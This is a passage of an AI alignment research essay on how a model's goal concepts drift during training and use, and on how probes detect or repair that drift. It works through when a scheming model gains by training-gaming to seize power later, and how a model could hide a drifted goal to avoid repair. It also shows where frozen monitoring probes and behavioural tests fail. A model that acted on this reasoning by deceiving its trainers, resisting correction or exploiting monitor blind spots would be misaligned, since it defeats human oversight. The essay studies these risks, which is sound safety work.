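The most striking example of a direction coming to classify things differently involves no training. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) mainly studied the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. They wrote sets of yes/no questions and recorded the model's activity as it processed each possible answer. They then used the questions on basic facts to fit a "factuality" direction that separated true answers from false ones.

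Their first attempt failed when a user told the model that it was "opposite day". After a few examples of inverted answers, the direction classified new false answers as true. It might have been tracking the expected answer instead of the true one, so they refitted it with opposite-day examples included. It then had to pick out true answers in both ordinary and opposite-day conversations.

Next, they replayed written conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In another, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. For each question, they subtracted the false answer's position along the factuality direction from the true answer's, then summed the differences. The total stayed clearly positive for generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. It became negative for questions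 on the conversation's topic, which means that true answers were now lower along the direction than false ones, on average.

The model's accuracy changed in a similar way. On general facts it was 99% without a conversation and 95% after either conversation. On questions about consciousness it fell from 86% to 36%, and on questions about chakras from 78% to zero. Each question had only two possible answers, so a model that had lost the information would still get about half right, and a score of zero suggests a reversal. The representations also flipped when the researchers held a live conversation with Gemma instead of replaying one. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version and almost absent in the 4-billion one. The effect appeared about a third of the way through the layers, as soon as factuality became readable, and persisted through the later layers.

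A general shift in address can't explain this, because the same frozen direction still worked for generic questions. It isn't referent drift either, because training causes referent drift and no weights changed here, so a new conversation would start from the original state. But if a goal depended on this direction as its measure of truth, its signal would still vary within a single conversation.

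The result could also be a change of belief. Someone who learns that a coin is plated stops counting it as solid gold without changing what "gold" means, and the model might similarly treat the conversation as evidence. Three further experiments make this less likely. In a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one claimed that they were conscious and the other denied it, and the representations flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. Science fiction stories had much less effect than the conversations. After the chakra conversation, one more exchange in which the model criticized its earlier answers moved the representations partway back.

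Lampinen and colleagues think the best explanation is role-play, in which the model represents whatever suits the part it is playing. If so, the direction's meaning may never have changed. It could have stood for "true according to the current speaker" from the start, which matches "true" as long as the speaker is a reliable assistant. The researchers' label would then have been wrong, and ordinary questions couldn't have revealed the error, even with the opposite-day check.

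The study doesn't establish that the model uses the factuality direction to choose its answers, because the recordings were made after each answer. In a separate test, the researchers pushed the model's activity just before the answer along a direction that normally makes "yes" more likely. This made "no" more likely after the chakra conversation, but still made "yes" more likely after the consciousness conversation. They tried only a few conversations and did not identify the mechanism.

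In studies of drift, an effect of context can be mistaken for re-carving. For example, if fine-tuning makes a model readier to adopt a certain role, its answers on some topic might swap sides between the tests before and after training, even though the concept is the same.

### How much each stage of training adds

Pretraining appears to add the most new structure. In Bayazit and colleagues' results for the language model OLMo, accuracy on verb agreement mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the model's activity kept changing up to 3 trillion. About 99% of that training came after accuracy had mostly levelled off.

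Fine-tuning seems to add much less. The Instruct model's fit to the shared dictionary and Du and colleagues' comparison of base and post-trained models both suggest that fine-tuning strengthens and supplements concepts more than it re-carves them, though neither tested borderline cases.

Reinforcement learning is harder to place, because researchers disagree about whether it gives language models new abilities or draws out ones they already have. Qwen's success with a recipe that failed on Llama supports the second view. So does the fact that training has no success to reinforce when the model always fails a task. With 16 attempts per task, as in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, a model that solves a task once in 100 attempts has about a 15% chance of at least one success. If it solves the task once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.16%. A short run therefore mostly reinforces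 what the model can already sometimes do. A longer run could go further, since progress on easier tasks may help the model start solving harder ones.

AlphaZero shows that reinforcement learning can build concepts from scratch, since its network started with random weights. But it had much richer feedback than a typical language model does. Before each move in its training games, a search ran 800 simulations from the current position to find a better move for the network to imitate. The network also learned to predict the game's result. Training used 4,096 positions at each of a million steps. The amount and detail of the feedback a model gets probably matter more than whether the method counts as reinforcement learning.

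Drawing out an existing ability could also re-carve a concept. Suppose a language model already represents plating but doesn't use it when counting gold coins. Reinforcement learning on sales to dealers might change the model's gold-coin concept to exclude plated coins. The model would have gained no new feature, and it might already have been able to tell the coins apart if asked. But a goal that points to the gold-coin concept would now have a different target. Evidence that reinforcement learning creates few new abilities is therefore only weak evidence that it leaves concepts unchanged.

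### A measurement on borderline cases

To find out whether training has re-carved a concept, researchers could fit a new probe at each checkpoint using only clear cases, such as solid gold coins and objects that are obviously not coins, and then apply it to plated coins. Leaving plated coins out of the fitting prevents old labels from forcing the probe to rebuild the old category. If the probe stayed 99% accurate on clear cases but the share of plated coins it counted as gold fell from 90% to 10%, that would be good evidence that the concept's boundary had moved. If the share stayed at 90%, the concept might have become stronger or moved within the model, but its coverage of plated coins would be the same.

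The weakness of this design is that clear cases don't determine where the probe draws the boundary. Two probes trained on different samples from the same stage might therefore disagree about plated coins. Researchers would need to fit many probes at each stage and count only changes larger than the usual disagreement among them. If probes from one stage accept between 60% and 95% of plated coins, a figure of 70% at a later stage is very little evidence of a change.

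If the network uses the new boundary, its price predictions for plated coins should change at about the same time as the probe's classification of them. Given the Gemma results, researchers should also repeat the test in several contexts, perhaps a sale, a museum catalogue and no context. If the classification varies as much between contexts as between stages of training, the concept may have no single boundary for training to move.

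To identify the cause, researchers could train two copies of the same model for the same length of time, one on tasks where plating matters and one on tasks where it doesn't. If only the first copy starts to exclude plated coins, the choice of tasks is responsible. If both do, the cause is something more general about the training. Repeating the comparison with continued pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would show which moves concept boundaries most for a given gain in ability.

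This still tests only the borderline cases that researchers think of in advance. McGrath and colleagues' analysis of errors suggests a way to find others. Researchers could run an early probe and a late probe on a large set of unlabelled inputs, giving each probe the activity from its own stage of training. They could then pick out the inputs on which the two probes disagree most. If these inputs have something in common, as the positions with a threatened queen did, they may reveal a change in the concept that nobody had predicted.

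## What depends on which kind of drift occurs

The kind of drift affects whether a model has reason to scheme, what it does if its goal changes, and what its trainers can do about it. The table lists the differences we expect in simple cases. We inferred them from the definitions, since nobody has measured drift in a goal, and each has exceptions.

| | Address drift | Referent drift |
|---|---|---|
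| Reason to scheme | Weak, because little of the old goal's value survives | Stronger, because much of it may survive |
| What the changed goal aims at | Noise, or something unrelated | Something coherent and related |
| A frozen probe for the concept | Gets worse | Can still look healthy |
| Repair | Refit the read-out | Choose which new concept the goal should follow |
| When it ends | When the weights stop changing | New information may still shift the concept during use |

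### Whether playing along still pays

Carlsmith treats a change in a model's goal, such as from paperclips to blue paperclips, as a discount on the value of gaining power later. Carlsmith also discounts for the chance that an escape fails, that rival AI systems take most of the power, or that the opportunity comes too late, as it would for a model that cares about gold coins over the next six months but can't escape for a year. The model then has to compare the discounted value with what it could get by not training-gaming.

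A toy calculation with made-up numbers shows how these fit together. Suppose later power would be worth 100 to the model's present goal if that goal survived unchanged, the chance of getting it is 0.5, and not training-gaming yields 10. If a share r of the goal's value survives training, playing along is worth

0.5 × r × 100 = 50r,

which is more than 10 only if r is above 0.2. If blue paint adds a quarter to the cost of a paperclip, the successor makes 80% as many paperclips, so r is 0.8 and playing along is worth 40.

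Suppose referent drift narrows "gold coin" to solid gold. The successor spends everything on solid coins. These also count under the old goal, but the same budget would have made more plated coins, which count too. The surviving share r is therefore the cost of a plated coin divided by the cost of a solid one. If plated coins cost half as much, r is 0.5, and the model should still play along.

Address drift is closer to all or nothing. After the 30-degree rotation in the earlier example, the successor makes only shiny things if shininess takes few enough resources to produce, so r is 0. If shininess takes too many, the successor keeps making coins and r is 1. A model that gave itself a 30% chance of still making coins would play along, and one that gave itself a 10% chance would not. In a real network, many features could contribute to the read-out, and a powerful agent would probably find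 at least one that takes fewer resources to produce than coins. This is the main reason to expect address drift to leave little of the old goal's value.

A model might not regard referent drift as a loss. Carlsmith mentions the view that an agent's true values are the ones it would reach through some ideal process of reflection, and notes that people seldom mind the small changes in their values that come from new books or relationships. A model could similarly decide that it had wanted solid gold all along. It seems much less likely to think this about an accidental taste for shininess.

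The main objection is that strong optimization can turn a small change in a concept into a large loss. Carlsmith acknowledges a tension between a modest discount and arguments that slightly different goals lead to very different outcomes when a powerful agent pursues them to extremes. In the coin example, suppose the concept changes exactly as before but plated coins now cost a hundredth as much as solid ones. Then r is only 0.01, and playing along is no longer worthwhile.

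An agent that wants only a few coins loses less from referent drift, but it also has less reason to scheme. Carlsmith notes that a model that wants at least one paperclip has little to gain from a takeover if it can make a dozen now. At the other extreme, he imagines a model that expects 10⁷⁰ paperclips from a successful takeover and a dozen from not training-gaming. Even with a one-in-a-million chance of success, training-gaming is the better choice if more than about 10⁻⁶³ of the goal's value survives. Almost any chance of keeping its goal would be enough for this model, whichever kind of drift it expected. The kind of drift therefore matters most for models with moderate ambitions.

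The kind of drift also matters more if the goal has to survive several rounds of training. Carlsmith describes a case in which GPT-6 can't escape but GPT-8 can. If a goal went through three rounds and kept the same share of its value in each, it would have to keep about 59% per round for a fifth to remain at the end. If the successors were trained separately, the earlier model would also need some way to pass its goal on to them.

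These incentives depend on what the model expects. A model that doesn't foresee drift will play along anyway, and the power it gains will serve whatever its goal has become by then.

### What the agent would do instead

An agent whose read-out no longer picks out the original concept can still behave consistently. A fixed read-out gives every imagined future a definite value, so the agent could competently pursue a mixture of features that no human has a word for. Its behavior would look erratic if the read-out had come to respond to irrelevant details, such as how a plan is worded, because the agent might then accept a plan under one description and reject it under another.

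The new goal should be easier to guess after referent drift than after address drift. Someone who knew that the agent used to want gold coins and had since learned about plating could predict that it might now want only solid ones. The change is also easy to miss, because collecting solid gold coins looks like a reasonable way to pursue the original goal.

The contrast is weaker when the contaminating feature is related to the concept. If address drift leads an agent to collect polished brass, its concept of a coin may appear to have widened to include all shiny metal. Its price predictions would help distinguish the two kinds of drift, because after address drift the agent would still price brass as brass. Referent drift can also produce a strange goal if training replaces the concept entirely, as when an agent adopts a physics without atoms.

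Address drift could also stop a goal from affecting what an agent does. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a frozen probe stopped flagging harmful text during fine-tuning because the scores of harmful and harmless text both fell, putting the harmful text below the probe's fixed cutoff. A new probe could still separate the two. If a goal's signal fell in the same way, the effect would depend on how the agent used the signal. An agent that picks the future with the highest signal would be unaffected if every future's signal fell by the same amount, but an agent that acts only when the signal passes a threshold might never act on the goal again. The honest assistant with a goal about floods could fail this way without anyone noticing until a flood occurred.

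### What a frozen probe would reveal

Duan fitted probes for four safety-related properties to two instruction-tuned models, then tested how often the frozen probes failed after 12 kinds of update to the models. A big drop was a fall of at least 0.05 in AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, caused a big drop in at most 3.3% of cases. Fine-tuning caused a big drop in 43 to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and left about one probe in seven unusable.

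Across all the updates, probes for private information had a big drop in 57% of cases, compared with only 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Duan calls such failures "invisible without remeasurement", because a stale probe keeps producing scores and nothing in them shows that they have become unreliable.

Even a large rotation doesn't always harm a probe. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted probes for unsafe requests to four base models and applied them to two successors of each, one trained on a stronger model's written reasoning and the other an ordinary chat model. The direction separating unsafe from safe requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC on the original set of prompts changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. This agrees with Duan's result for the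 most stable type of probe on the same set of prompts.

In Tsatsos's illustration of how this can happen, the direction turns partly towards one along which the test prompts hardly vary. The coin example suggests why this wouldn't make a goal safe. Suppose shininess varies by only about 0.1 among the test objects. After the 30-degree rotation, coins still score 0.87 higher than other objects, and shininess adds variation of only about 0.05, so a frozen probe with the same weights separates the two almost perfectly. But if the agent can make something with a shininess of 10, that object scores 5 even with no gold in it. An agent looks for the inputs that raise its signal most, and these may not be among the inputs that researchers happened to collect for the probe test.

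Referent drift is harder to detect with a frozen probe because the probe still classifies clear cases correctly. A test would show the change only if it included borderline cases that the drift affected.

Tsatsos found a similar blind spot in probes that hadn't drifted in this way. The probes' AUC on the original prompts was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than a text-only classifier's. Those prompts include safe questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. But on a separate collection, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes were partly responding to how harmful a request sounded. If training narrowed a model's concept of harm from "sounds harmful" to "would cause harm", a test with few harmless requests that sound harmful would barely show the change.

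Behavioural tests may not help with either kind of drift if the goal is idle. A schemer that now wants shiny things and one that now wants solid gold coins would both keep doing what their trainers reward. Researchers would have to measure the goal's internal signal, which requires finding its read-out first.

### Restoring the old goal

Address drift has a simple repair if researchers kept a copy of the old network. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and updated models, fitted a map from the new activity back to the old, and applied the frozen probe to the result. Of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and this method was enough for all of them. Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70, which is a fairly low standard. But the probes for private information, which had degraded most, returned to an AUC of 0.853 to 0.861,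 compared with 0.855 originally.

Engineers could in principle apply the same map to a goal. If the goal's signal used to be w·h and the activity is now h′, then

w·(Ah′) = (Aᵀw)·h′,

so replacing the read-out's weights w with Aᵀw has the same effect as mapping all the activity back. In the 30-degree example, this changes the weights from (1, 0) to (0.87, −0.5), and the goal tracks coins again. The engineers would need to know which weights make up the goal's read-out, which Duan's method didn't require because the researchers had built the probes themselves.

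Refitting doesn't always recover all the accuracy that the original probe lost. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's reinforcement learning run on code, it recovered only about half.

Another approach is to use a read-out that depends less on a fixed address. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests probes that describe each input by its relation to a set of anchor examples. Rotating the whole space doesn't change these relations. One version of the method substantially reduced the damage from fine-tuning a model to refuse harmful requests. A version using local anchors reduced the damage in a 3-billion-parameter model but increased it in a 7-billion-parameter one.

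Referent drift requires engineers to decide what the goal should cover, as well as to measure the network. Once the model distinguishes solid coins from plated ones, its goal could cover only solid coins, both kinds, or anything with a gold surface. The old training may not favour any of these, much as an agent trained only on carbon-12 has no settled goal about carbon-13. For a goal of refusing harmful requests, engineers would have to decide whether a frightening but harmless question counts, and they can't settle this by measuring the network more accurately.

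Using Duan's method would settle this choice without anyone noticing. Like a refitted read-out, the map could rebuild the old, broader category if the updated network still represents plating. The repaired goal would then count plated coins again, even if excluding them was an improvement.

A model may have reason to avoid a repair. If its goal has drifted from coins to shininess, restoring the coin read-out would destroy most of what it now values. A model that understood this would have the same motive to hide its goal as any other schemer. This is a reason to make repairs early and often, before the old and new goals differ greatly.

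### Whether drift ends with training

If a network's weights are fixed, the same input always produces the same activity, so it seems address drift must stop when training does. New information could still change what a concept covers. An agent might read a persuasive article arguing that gold-plated coins are gold coins for every practical purpose, and treat them as gold coins for the rest of its task. By contrast, reading that a particular dealer's coins are plated would only change its beliefs about those coins.

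The division between training and use is not sharp, because a language model's input includes everything earlier in its context. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) found that enough examples of familiar concepts in unfamiliar roles can reorganize a model's representations without changing its weights. When the concepts already had strong relations to one another, as the days of the week do, the new arrangement appeared but did not displace the old one. A goal's fixed read-out could therefore misread its concept partway through a long task. Lampinen and colleagues' result for factuality in Gemma suggests a similar risk.

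These effects should disappear when the context does, whereas drift in the weights persists. But an agent that keeps notes could carry some of the old context into each new task. The effects might then last as long as the notes and could build up.

Weights may also change after deployment. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding-tool company Cursor trains its model on users' responses and releases an updated version as often as every five hours. At that rate there would be 1,752 updates a year, so even tiny updates could matter if they consistently push the same way. If each one turned a concept by 0.02 degrees in the same direction, the total after a year would be 35 degrees. Turns in random directions would mostly cancel out, leaving a typical total of about 0.8 degrees.

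Feedback from users would help correct any read-out that affects the model's everyday work. An idle read-out would be exposed to the same changes in the model, but feedback wouldn't correct it. Cursor checks each new version on coding tests before releasing it, but a model could pass these tests even if an unused goal had drifted. According to *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of methods for updating models over time, researchers are also developing models that learn while answering questions, by changing either their weights or some other stored state. Such models may have no final version whose goal researchers could check once and then rely on.

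### Pointing a search at a chosen concept

Drift matters for intended goals as well as schemers' goals. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes that engineers install an AI's goal directly, a strategy called "Just Retarget the Search". They would find the concept inside the AI that corresponds to what they want, such as the user's intention, then find the process the AI uses to search for plans and rewire it to aim at that concept.

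This assumes that the AI has a suitable concept and a general search process that can serve different goals. If both hold, engineers no longer have to hope that training produces the goal they intended. They still have to choose a good target, and Wentworth thinks aiming a superintelligence at a slightly wrong one would be disastrous.

Wentworth expects that engineers would have to retarget the search regularly during training, so that the AI doesn't become misaligned before they retarget it. Address drift is another reason to do this regularly, since less of any other feature leaks into the read-out if engineers correct it after each small turn. They would have to find the concept again each time, because reinstalling the old weights would just restore the old address.

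Regular retargeting would not solve referent drift. Wentworth warns that the target "may fall apart" unless the AI can handle changes in its basic concepts. Even if the concept survives, *The Pointer Resolution Problem* argues that new knowledge can leave several ways to interpret the original target. If engineers reconnected the search to whatever concept now had the old label, they would be accepting the model's new boundaries for that concept, perhaps without examining them.

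A more basic objection is that there may be no general search process to redirect. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, one commenter argued that search without shortcuts takes too much computation, since a model can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans when it can perform only 10¹⁵ operations. Another argued that if the chess program Stockfish's goal became having as many pawns as possible, its shortcuts for recognizing winning positions would no longer help. Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, straight-line distance is a useful guide in a maze wherever the exit is. Wentworth also noted that people can apply their general problem-solving ability to tasks as different as finding housing and organizing online events.

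If the shortcuts depend on the goal, drift becomes harder to repair. Each shortcut might have its own read-out for the concept, so correcting the main one would leave the others aimed at something else. An agent might then judge finished plans by how many coins they produce, but only propose plans that produce shiny things.

*Searching for Goals* reports an attempt to retarget a small agent trained to play Craftax, a survival and crafting game. Probes of the agent's activity could predict which goals it seemed to be pursuing, but no better than probes given only the game's raw state. Pushing the activity along the probes' directions didn't change what the agent pursued. Changing its weights worked better. Copies of the agent were trained on new rewards, such as killing cows, and only the weights that had changed most were transferred to the original. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 of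 the agent's 5 million weights was enough for the original to do as well at the new task as the retrained copy.

However, different goals involved different sets of weights, and the experiment found no common slot that could hold any goal. The post concludes that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals and does not plan over long periods. The experiment shows that engineers can change a goal without finding a pointer to rewrite, though it doesn't rule out a general search process in a much larger model. In an agent like the one tested, engineers would have to look for drift in many separate reflexes.

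Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025), an update on this research programme, still aims to find a good target among an AI's concepts and retarget the search. It says the theory of natural latents explains a good deal about what information has to be passed around, but much less about how to represent it. This suggests the theory could help predict which concepts will keep their boundaries, and so avoid referent drift, but engineers can't yet use it to predict where the AI will represent those concepts.

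The theory may also be least helpful for the targets people care about most. A commenter on the update argued that concepts such as love and humour depend on how human minds work, so an AI may not find them natural. If that is right, an AI might seldom use these concepts, which would leave their addresses and boundaries freer to change. Wentworth guessed in his original post that the user's intention would be easier to express in an AI's concepts than human values would. The user's intention may also be a more stable target, because an assistant has to work out what its users want in almost every task.
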